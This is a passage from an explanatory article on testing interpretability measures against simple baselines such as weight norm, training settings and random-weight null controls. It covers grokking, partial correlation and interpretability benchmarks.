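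4. The baseline's success suggests that good predictions were likely either way.

The measure's accuracy, taken alone, therefore gives little or no reason to believe the account.

Some made-up probabilities show the size of the effect. Suppose an account has a 50% chance of being true, and that a true account would give a good predictor 90% of the time. If false accounts give good predictors only 10% of the time, finding that this account gives a good predictor raises the chance that it is true to 90%. If the outcome is so easy to predict that false accounts give good predictors 85% of the time, the chance rises only to 51%.

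The chance that the account is true stays at or above 50% in both cases, so a tie doesn't show that it is false. Distance travelled can predict a car's fuel use about as well as a count of piston strokes, even though the engine burns its fuel in the cylinders. The argument also covers only the evidence from prediction. Experiments that remove the key frequencies also support the account of how transformers add numbers with waves, and a tie between a Fourier measure and the norm would not affect that evidence.

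Step 4 is the easiest to challenge. A baseline may predict generalization well because it depends on the mechanism, as distance depends on the engine. In that case, the baseline's success doesn't show how well the interpretability measure would have done if the explanation had been false.

Applying a measure to a network that lacks the proposed mechanism tests the explanation more directly than comparing the measure with weight norm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because the researchers had not corrected for testing many places at once. The paper similarly reports that a simple probe of a language model with random weights had some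 success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. A tie between trained and random networks is more damaging to an explanation than a tie with weight norm, because it shows that the measure can score well when the explanation is false.

### What could be causing what

After the norm matched the LLC in van Wingerden's experiment, a participant asked whether the LLC causes both the norm and the test loss, the norm causes the LLC and the test loss, or a third factor causes all three. The participant also wondered whether it makes sense to talk about these quantities causing each other.

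The weight norm and the interpretability measure both come from the same weights, so nobody can change either one without changing the weights, and the effect may depend on how and when they do it. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example with support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. Training chooses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose there is a single input between −4 and 4. If the closest examples of the two classes lie at 2 and −2, the smallest possible weight is 0.5. If they lie at 0.5 and −0.5, it is 2. A narrower gap between the classes therefore means a larger norm, and a theoretical upper limit on the error rate rises with the norm. But the norm here is an effect of the data and the training rule, and multiplying the finished weight by ten changes none of the classifier's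 answers. In a grokking network, by contrast, holding the norm high during training delayed generalization.

Several causal arrangements are compatible with a tie, and different evidence would identify each one:

| What causes what | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The measure and the baseline respond to the same property | They stay matched in new tasks and architectures, and no change to the network moves only one of them |
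| The baseline drives both the measure and the outcome | Changing the baseline changes both, but changing the measure at a fixed baseline does not affect the outcome |
| The measured mechanism drives both the baseline and the outcome | Changing the mechanism changes both, but changing the baseline alone does not affect the outcome |
| Another factor, such as training time, drives all three | When that factor is constant, neither the measure nor the baseline predicts the outcome |
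| The measure and the baseline carry separate information | They make mistakes on different networks, and each improves on predictions from the other |

Perplexity and a model's average log-probability measure the same property by definition. The LLC and the norm also seemed to measure the same property in van Wingerden's runs, but they moved in opposite directions in the regression transformer, so they don't measure the same property in general.

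A measure can also tie with a baseline and still provide information that the baseline lacks. Suppose each classifies 80 of 100 networks correctly. If they are wrong about the same 20 networks, one of them is redundant. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right about 64 networks, both wrong about 4, and disagree about 32. Combining them then shows which predictions to trust, although it doesn't raise the accuracy above 80%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, each is right half the time. The hierarchical heads that Li and colleagues found provided some separate information, because they still helped to predict a network's rule when depth and weight decay were fixed.

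### Which way the arrow points in grokking

Researchers still dispute whether a small norm causes generalization or results from it. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) write that a smaller norm may help a network find a solution that generalizes, or finding that solution may let the network shrink its weights without losing accuracy. They propose a third factor, the effective learning rate, which is the size of the training steps relative to the size of the weights. For optimizers like Adam it is roughly η/‖W‖, so halving the norm would have the same effect as doubling the learning rate η.

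One experiment tested whether a network's weight norm has to fall for it to generalize. It trained a small transformer without LayerNorm on modular addition, using 20% of the equations and many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In half of the experiment, the weights were periodically rescaled to their original norm. These networks generalized quickly and consistently, so a falling norm was unnecessary. Networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to generalize as quickly and consistently.

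The experiment doesn't show that the norm matters only through the effective learning rate, because the team didn't compare different norms at the same ratio of learning rate to norm. The clamp experiment by Truong and colleagues suggests that the norm also matters in some other way. In their network, an eightfold increase in the learning rate made grokking 3.2 times as fast. If only the ratio mattered, a 15% higher norm would be equivalent to a 13% lower learning rate, which on the same trend would delay grokking by about 8%, but the actual delay was more than threefold.

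Training time is a plausible third factor in any single run, since the norm, the LLC and the test loss all drift as training continues. Researchers can test for it by making the same event happen at a different step. Lyle and colleagues trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for hundreds of thousands of steps, and then raised it. The networks grokked soon afterwards if the new rate was 0.01 but not if it was 0.001, so elapsed time didn't determine the outcome. Rescaling kept the norm of the weight matrices nearly constant in these runs, so the norm couldn't have signalled the change. The share of neurons that switched between active and inactive, a representational measure, did rise in the networks that grokked, but the learning rate alone would have predicted the outcome just as well.

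Across many finished networks, the third factor may be a training setting. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) examined a measure of the geometry of the weights' path during training. For some batch sizes, the learning rate strongly influenced the measure's correlation with the generalization gap. The paper used a method from Jiang and colleagues to check whether the measure and the gap are still related once the learning rate is known. If they aren't, the learning rate may be changing both. This check covers only recorded settings, and a small sample can miss a real relationship.

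Interventions can miss real effects too. Truong and colleagues describe an experiment by Rupa on neural collapse, a late stage of training in which a classifier's signals for each class bunch together. Rupa scaled the signals to 0.3 or 3 times their natural size, then let training continue normally. The signals returned to their usual size and the timing of the collapse barely changed, which Rupa took as evidence that their size wasn't a cause. But a sustained change to the weight norm has a large effect on grokking, even though a brief change has little effect because the norm also returns to its usual value.

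### When the baseline is the cause

A baseline is called trivial because it requires little, but it may still affect the outcome. For the timing of grokking in small networks without LayerNorm, the causal evidence is stronger for the weight norm than for most internal measures. If a measure with weaker evidence predicts the timing only as well as the norm does, the norm is the better-supported explanation.

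Even when the weight norm predicts generalization as well as an interpretability measure does, it can't explain what the network learned. Truong and colleagues suggest that circuit formation determines what a network learns and the norm determines when it generalizes. Their evidence linking the two is that Fourier structure appears in the embedding while the norm is falling. They didn't intervene on the circuits, so the norm might drive the structure, or both might depend on something else.

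The norm doesn't fully explain timing either. Truong and colleagues cite a study by Minegishi and colleagues in which a sparse part of a network generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm. They also cite a study by Verma in which resetting the attention heads of a transformer that used LayerNorm changed how the heads later specialized. Clipping the weights to a matching norm didn't have this effect, so it depended on the structure of the heads rather than the norm.

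In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and its norm rose as it grokked. They could make grokking more dramatic or remove it entirely by adjusting a different setting, laziness, which determines how far a network can fit its data without changing its internal features. If we know only that the norm and an internal measure predict generalization equally well, we have no more reason to choose the norm as the explanation than to choose the internal measure.

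### Mechanisms that work against the outcome

Beating every baseline wouldn't show that an explanation is correct either. Some of the attention heads that predict the nesting rule seem to suppress it, so a measure can predict an outcome even when the mechanism it detects works against that outcome. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but makes these heads more common.

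Biderman and colleagues describe another case that leftovers from training seem to explain. Researchers once hoped to understand image classifiers through selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class, but later work found that this selectivity harms performance and is left over from early training. Anyone who assumed that these neurons produce the classifier's answers would have had their causal role backwards.

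### Predicting which inputs will fail

An explanation can sometimes predict things that a norm cannot. For example, the eighteen bracket transformers judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket, so they should reject `))((` and accept `())(`, although both are improperly nested. A network has only one weight norm, so the norm can at best predict how many strings the network gets wrong, not which ones.

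However, Li and colleagues found this rule by looking at the networks' answers to unfamiliar strings, so they did not predict it from the networks' internals. The norm is also too weak a baseline for predictions about individual inputs, because it is the same for every input. A fairer baseline would vary between inputs, as a network's confidence does.

Lee and colleagues use an imaginary translation system to show how an internal account could yield such forecasts. The system must choose a grammatical gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "man". For a female doctor, a neuron that represents "doctor" will activate and make the system wrongly choose the masculine form, while one that represents "man" won't activate.

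Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues examined how a language model performs a counting task. Gurnee and colleagues used the model's attention patterns to propose a specific way it would fail, and then constructed the equivalent of a visual illusion based on that proposal. This kind of success supports an explanation much more than a high correlation with test loss does, provided that simpler methods wouldn't have found the same inputs.

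### Instrumentalism and realism

How much a tie matters also depends on what interpretability is for. In the philosophy of science, realists hold that the things a successful theory describes, such as quarks, really exist. Instrumentalists, including the physicist Pierre Duhem, hold that the aim of science is to predict observations. Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist position. They treat hierarchical structure as part of their model of how a network behaves, and they consider this sufficient if the structure leaves traces that let them predict the network's answers.

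They point out that geneticists also learn from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance of painkillers, and that interventions can mislead. For example, gene editing can activate a protein that suppresses tumors. Researchers who edit genes may then unintentionally select cells in which that protein's response is defective, which distorts studies of cancer.

A tie with a baseline is more serious for an instrumentalist than for a realist, who could still believe the explanation on other grounds. If prediction is the only aim, a simpler predictor that is equally accurate makes the internal measure redundant wherever the tie holds. For bracket networks with familiar settings, the training settings predicted better than the attention heads, so an instrumentalist should have preferred the settings there.

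Realists want more than prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that they describe things really in the network. Biderman and colleagues consider prediction a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding, since someone can fit a curve to past training runs without knowing what causes it. They call a predictor that explains nothing an "opaque success". Their example of a good prediction is one Charles Darwin made in 1862, when he saw an orchid that keeps its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 cm long and concluded that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it must exist. Biologists found the moth more than four decades later.

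*Dead Salmons* sides with the pragmatists, who value explanations for prediction and control, but its main argument applies to realists too. It scores an explanation e by its average error over a set of questions about the network:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If two explanations share the lowest error, the evidence can't choose between them. For the translation neuron, "doctor" and "man" both have zero error on questions about the training data, and only new questions, such as those about female doctors, can separate them. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't always help, because many incompatible circuits can be equally faithful and equally small. A realist who wants to find the true mechanism therefore has to break such ties first.

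The two positions agree more when predictions have to hold under new conditions. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the predictor with the smallest worst-case error across all possible interventions on its inputs is the one that follows the true causes. An instrumentalist who wants predictions that reliable has a reason to look for causes. But Dziugaite and colleagues also warn that no theory can withstand every intervention, and that accepting only causal measures could exclude some that work well in many situations. For example, a falling norm can be a useful sign of approaching generalization in networks with weight decay, though it would not have helped with Kumar and colleagues' network, whose norm rose.

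## How to test an interpretability measure against baselines

Realists and instrumentalists both need to know whether an internal measure predicts anything that easier-to-compute baselines don't. The most direct test is to add the measure to a predictive model that already contains the baselines and check whether the model's predictions improve on new networks. Few of the studies described above report how much their measure adds to the baselines, usually because they left out one or two comparisons.

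### A procedure in eight steps

1. Write down the prediction target before looking at the results, including the outcome, the time of the measurement and the score. In the entropy study, Truong and colleagues give two very different lead times for the same ten runs. Entropy dropped sharply about 1,020 steps before grokking on average. They also report about 12,000 steps of advance warning, counted from the first checkpoint at which the forecast was within 20% of the right answer. By that standard, always guessing the average grokking step of 14,360 would give warning from step 0 in any run that grokked between about 12,000 and 18,000 steps.

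2. List the baselines, including the training step and the training settings. The settings alone predicted the bracket transformers' rule with an AUROC of 0.95, higher than any attention measure on the same random splits.

3. Give every predictor the same data, tuning and fitted thresholds. In the entropy study, only entropy got a fitted threshold, which made the norm look worse by comparison.

4. Score the measure within groups of similar networks as well as over all of them. Martin and Mahoney found Simpson's paradox in the competition networks, and they note that a single aggregate score would have hidden it.

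5. Hold out whole training settings, because the baseline's advantage on the bracket transformers disappeared when Li and colleagues did so. For checkpoints, hold out whole runs.

6. Compare networks with the same norm. The entropy study found pairs of checkpoints with nearly identical norms but very different entropies and test accuracies. However, the norm in those runs levelled off while training continued, so two checkpoints with the same norm can be thousands of steps apart. Any quantity that keeps drifting would differ between them, so the pairs should also match on training step.

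7. Change the norm and the measure separately. This takes four groups of networks: one unchanged, one with only the norm changed, one with only the measure changed, and one with both changed. The entropy study lacked the group with only the norm changed, so it couldn't separate the two effects.

8. Check that the measure has settled before using it to describe a finished network. In Truong's snapshot audit, the effective rank at grokking was typically three to five times its final value. The audit also checks that the supposed final value has itself levelled off.

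Step 7 also needs a control for the intervention itself. For example, Truong compared copies of one network that all went through the same rescaling but were held at different norms.

The baselines in step 2 depend on the prediction target:

| Prediction target | Baselines to include |
|---|---|
| When a network will grok | Training step, weight decay, learning rate, weight norm, size of the logits |
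| Which finished network generalizes best | Training settings, training accuracy, norm of each layer, number of weights |
| Which rule a network applies to unfamiliar inputs | Training settings, accuracy on familiar data, weight norm |
| When a language model gains an ability | Batch size, context length, training step, loss on relevant examples |
| Whether a particular answer is correct | The model's confidence, answer length, word counts, activation norm |

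A measure that passes all eight steps on one architecture can still fail on another. Truong found that in networks without attention, a higher clamped norm went with a lower final effective rank, with a rank correlation of −1.0. In Truong's preregistered test of the same relationship on a transformer, the correlation was 0.14. Without preregistration, it would have been easy to report only the first result. Zhang and Louis propose a fragility audit for a related risk, that a measure changes with the optimizer or learning rate while test error stays about the same.

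### Partial correlation

Exact matches on the norm are often hard to find. Partial correlation estimates from all the networks how closely a measure M would follow accuracy A if the norm N stayed the same:

r(M, A given N) = (r_MA − r_MN × r_NA) / √((1 − r_MN²)(1 − r_NA²))

r_MA is the ordinary correlation between the measure M and accuracy A, and the other two terms are the correlations of M and A with the norm. The formula gives the same result as predicting M and A separately from the norm with straight lines, then correlating the errors of the two predictions.

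Suppose that a measure has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, the norm has a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy, and the measure and the norm have a correlation of 0.90 with each other. Then

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.7225)) = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15

so the measure's correlation falls from 0.80 to about 0.15 once we account for the norm. The norm keeps a correlation of about 0.50 once we account for the measure. In terms of R², the norm alone explains 72.3% of the variance in accuracy, and adding the measure raises this to 72.9%. The measure's added predictive value is therefore only 0.6 percentage points, although on its own it would explain 64%.

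The entropy study published all three correlations needed for this calculation. Entropy's correlation with the remaining steps is 0.733. The norm's has a magnitude of 0.433 and is negative, since its fitted curve slopes downward. The correlation between entropy and the norm is −0.248, though this figure also includes some checkpoints from after grokking, so the result is approximate. If these are all ordinary linear correlations, entropy's partial correlation is about 0.72, only slightly below 0.733. Entropy therefore seems to contain a lot of information that the norm doesn't.

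A more demanding test would control for the training step, to check whether entropy distinguishes runs that will grok early from runs that will grok late. Truong and colleagues didn't report the correlations needed for this test.

Partial correlation also removes only linear relationships, so a measure that was just the square of the norm could keep a high partial correlation without adding information. Comparing how well flexible models predict generalization with and without the measure, on networks they weren't fitted to, avoids this problem. A low partial correlation can also hide a real mechanism. If a circuit improves generalization by letting the network shrink its weights, holding the norm constant removes part of the circuit's effect. Partial correlation can therefore show that a measure is redundant for prediction, but establishing causation requires experiments.

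### Why a few training runs aren't enough

The numerator in the example, 0.035, is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so small errors in the correlations can change the partial correlation a lot. It would be 0.28 if the correlation between the measure and the norm were 0.85 instead of 0.90, and −0.05 if that correlation were 0.95.

Errors of that size are normal in a small sample. A correlation of 0.90 measured on ten networks has a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. These are the intervals for the partial correlation of 0.15:

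| Independent networks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.57 to 0.74 |
| 100 | −0.05 to 0.34 |
| 1,436 | 0.10 to 0.20 |

The interval would exclude zero only with about 170 independent networks. The last row treats all the checkpoints in the entropy comparison as independent, which makes the estimate look far more precise than it is. For entropy's partial correlation of 0.72, an interval based on ten runs goes from about 0.10 to 0.94. That interval is rough, since each run contains more than one useful observation, but it shows that ten runs leave the correlation very uncertain.

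A better way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample whole runs. The researcher draws ten runs at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the partial correlation. Repeating this many times gives a spread of results that reflects differences between runs, though the spread is itself uncertain with only ten runs.

Much interpretability research uses fewer than ten networks. Biderman and colleagues point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Such a study can show how that model works but can't estimate how well a circuit's strength predicts generalization in other models.

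### Simple baseline strength

In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues introduced a score called simple baseline strength, the share of a method's advantage over a trivial predictor that a simple baseline recovers:

strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (method score − trivial score)

A baseline with a strength of 0 does no better than the trivial predictor, and one with a strength of 1 matches the method. Across the 36 scientific tasks, the median strength was 0.955 and the mean was 0.857.

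For the bracket transformers, random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and we can treat the hierarchical-head rule as the method under test. From the AUROCs given earlier, the strength of the training settings is

- (0.95 − 0.5) / (0.85 − 0.5) ≈ 1.29 on random splits
- (0.54 − 0.5) / (0.73 − 0.5) ≈ 0.17 on held-out settings.

The figure of 0.17 overstates the head rule's advantage over the baseline because, as discussed earlier, the training settings had almost no chance of predicting well in that test. The 15 general attention statistics are a fairer baseline for it. Their strength was 1.09 in both tests, and 0.85 in the question task. Looking inside the network clearly helped predict which seeds would learn nesting, but looking specifically for hierarchical heads helped in only one of the two tasks.

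The same score can summarize results from very different studies. For example, in AxBench's concept detection test, word counts had a strength of 0.99 relative to SAE features chosen with labelled examples.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the method barely beats chance. If the method has an AUROC of 0.52 and the baseline has 0.54, the ratio is 2, although the AUROCs differ by only 0.02. The ratio also compares the two predictors separately, so it doesn't show whether combining them would improve prediction.

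The result also depends on how much effort goes into the baseline. On a separate set of nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues' language model wrote baselines with an average strength of 0.88 when it had one attempt and 30 minutes of computing time. With five hours to improve them, the average was 0.96. The difference is not statistically significant with only nine tasks, and the model could also read more about the tasks in the longer runs. But an interpretability researcher who works for months on a new measure and an afternoon on the baselines should expect a similar bias in favor of the measure. Some of the "simple" baselines in the study were also fairly sophisticated, unlike the trivial ones discussed above. Of the 157 programs that produced usable predictions, 47 used PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks.

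### Null controls

A baseline is a different way of making the same prediction as the interpretability measure. A null control applies the measure to a case that lacks what the measure is supposed to detect, such as a network with random weights.

Researchers have used randomized networks as controls for years. In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, tested maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. The maps could still look plausible after the team randomized the classifier's weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts. Other researchers found in 2018 and 2019 that probes could extract a surprising amount of information from randomized networks.

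*Dead Salmons* turns this check into a statistical test. The researcher chooses a score, such as probe accuracy, and applies the whole method to the trained network and to B random copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, p = 8/101, or about 0.08. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 5% threshold.

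The paper compared probes of BERT, an older language model, with probes of 100 random copies. When the probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When they identified parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The test measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain this information. A word's own vector often reveals its part of speech, and random layers don't destroy that information.

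In another experiment, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers after them had random weights. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through the random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The later layers of the trained model therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

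Each null control keeps some things and removes others, so a high score means something different in each case:

| Null control | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The score doesn't depend on training |
| Random layers after trained word vectors | The word vectors already contain the information |
| Shuffled labels | The method can find apparent patterns by chance |
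| Control task | The probe can memorize arbitrary labels |

In a shuffled-label test, a researcher keeps the activations, randomly shuffles the correct answers among the examples, and repeats the entire analysis. The repeat has to include any search for the best feature, so that the result shows how good the best match tends to be by chance.

A control task is similar, but each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears. For example, "cat" might always belong to class 3 and "run" always to class 1. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. If a probe has 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on the control task, most of its success could come from memorization. Memorization is a much less likely explanation if its control accuracy is only 40%.

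A control must also be able to change the score. *Dead Salmons* suggests randomly rotating a layer's activations as a null that takes little compute. Rotation doesn't change spectral entropy or the activation norm, and an ordinary linear probe would do just as well after it, so this null is mainly useful for claims about individual neurons. Random weights can have a different norm from the trained weights, so it is safer to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix, as in some of the SAE experiments on Pythia.

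Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random SAEs as a control for new SAE designs. In the concept-detection test, their mildest control recovered 86% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, by the formula for simple baseline strength. That control could still learn a lot, so it should be used alongside the stricter versions, which have fully fixed directions or encoders.

### Benchmarks and reporting standards

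With a shared benchmark, researchers might not each have to choose their own baselines. But in a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues wrote that the field still lacks widely accepted standards. Developers judge SAEs by reconstruction, sparsity or feature quality, and circuit-finding methods by coverage, faithfulness or the amount of compute used, so improvements are hard to compare. Barez and colleagues suggest testing methods on small models whose mechanisms are already known and on a wider range of real behaviors.

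*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five language models. One track tests how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. The other tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable, such as the country in the earlier city task. In that second track, distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best, and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. Ranking SAEs only against each other would not have revealed this.

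*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB. In the circuit track, entrants upload several circuits or an importance score for each component. The organizers measure how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behavior. In the other track, entrants upload a way to convert activations into features and the location of the relevant feature. The organizers change that feature and check whether the model's behavior changes as expected. Combining several methods worked well in the circuit track, and nonlinear methods brought large improvements in the other. The stated upload requirements don't include a baseline or null control.

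AxBench includes baselines such as word counts and prompting. Korznikov and colleagues used tests from SAEBench, a standard collection for SAEs, but had to add the random controls themselves. MIB includes neurons as a baseline, but neither of its tracks tests whether a measure predicts generalization. A benchmark for that would need to include many trained networks, hold out whole training settings, and provide the training settings as a baseline. The networks from the 2020 competition are closer to this than any of the newer benchmarks.

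*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the clearest proposal for requiring null controls. Under its reporting standard, researchers should state which behavior they are explaining, which explanations they considered and how they measured error. They should also report how much error remains, how uncertain the result is and which null controls they used. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

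Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit leaves the output correct because the other is enough. A researcher could therefore explain the network perfectly with A alone or B alone, and neither explanation is simpler. But if the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the explanation with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way. Only the explanation with both units predicts every result correctly.

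Lee and colleagues set a similar but more general standard: claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Researchers can still choose a question that favors a particular explanation, but a reporting standard makes that choice visible.

### Does this penalize exploratory work?

A researcher who examines a network without knowing what to expect has no prediction target, and therefore no baseline to beat. Requiring a baseline at that stage could discourage useful work, such as finding the SAE feature that revealed mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset.

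*Dead Salmons* accepts this objection and excludes exploratory work from its framework, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Its requirements apply once a researcher claims that a result is true of the network. A project can also include both exploration and testing. Bae and colleagues explored many weight statistics but recorded their prediction before testing new families of models.

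The exemption only works if someone eventually runs the tests. Lee and colleagues cite Leavitt and Morcos, who argued that attention maps and similar pictures often help researchers build intuitions without giving them a falsifiable claim. If others then cite such a picture as evidence of a mechanism, they are treating an untested exploratory result as an accepted explanation.

Another common objection is that controls take too much compute. *Dead Salmons* replies that many controls require no retraining, and that some need only a single run of the model. This answers the objection for probes, but not for every measure. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, and estimating how well a measure predicts grokking can require hundreds of complete training runs. When compute is limited, it makes sense to start with the training step, the training settings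 and the weight norm, since researchers can usually get them from files they already have.
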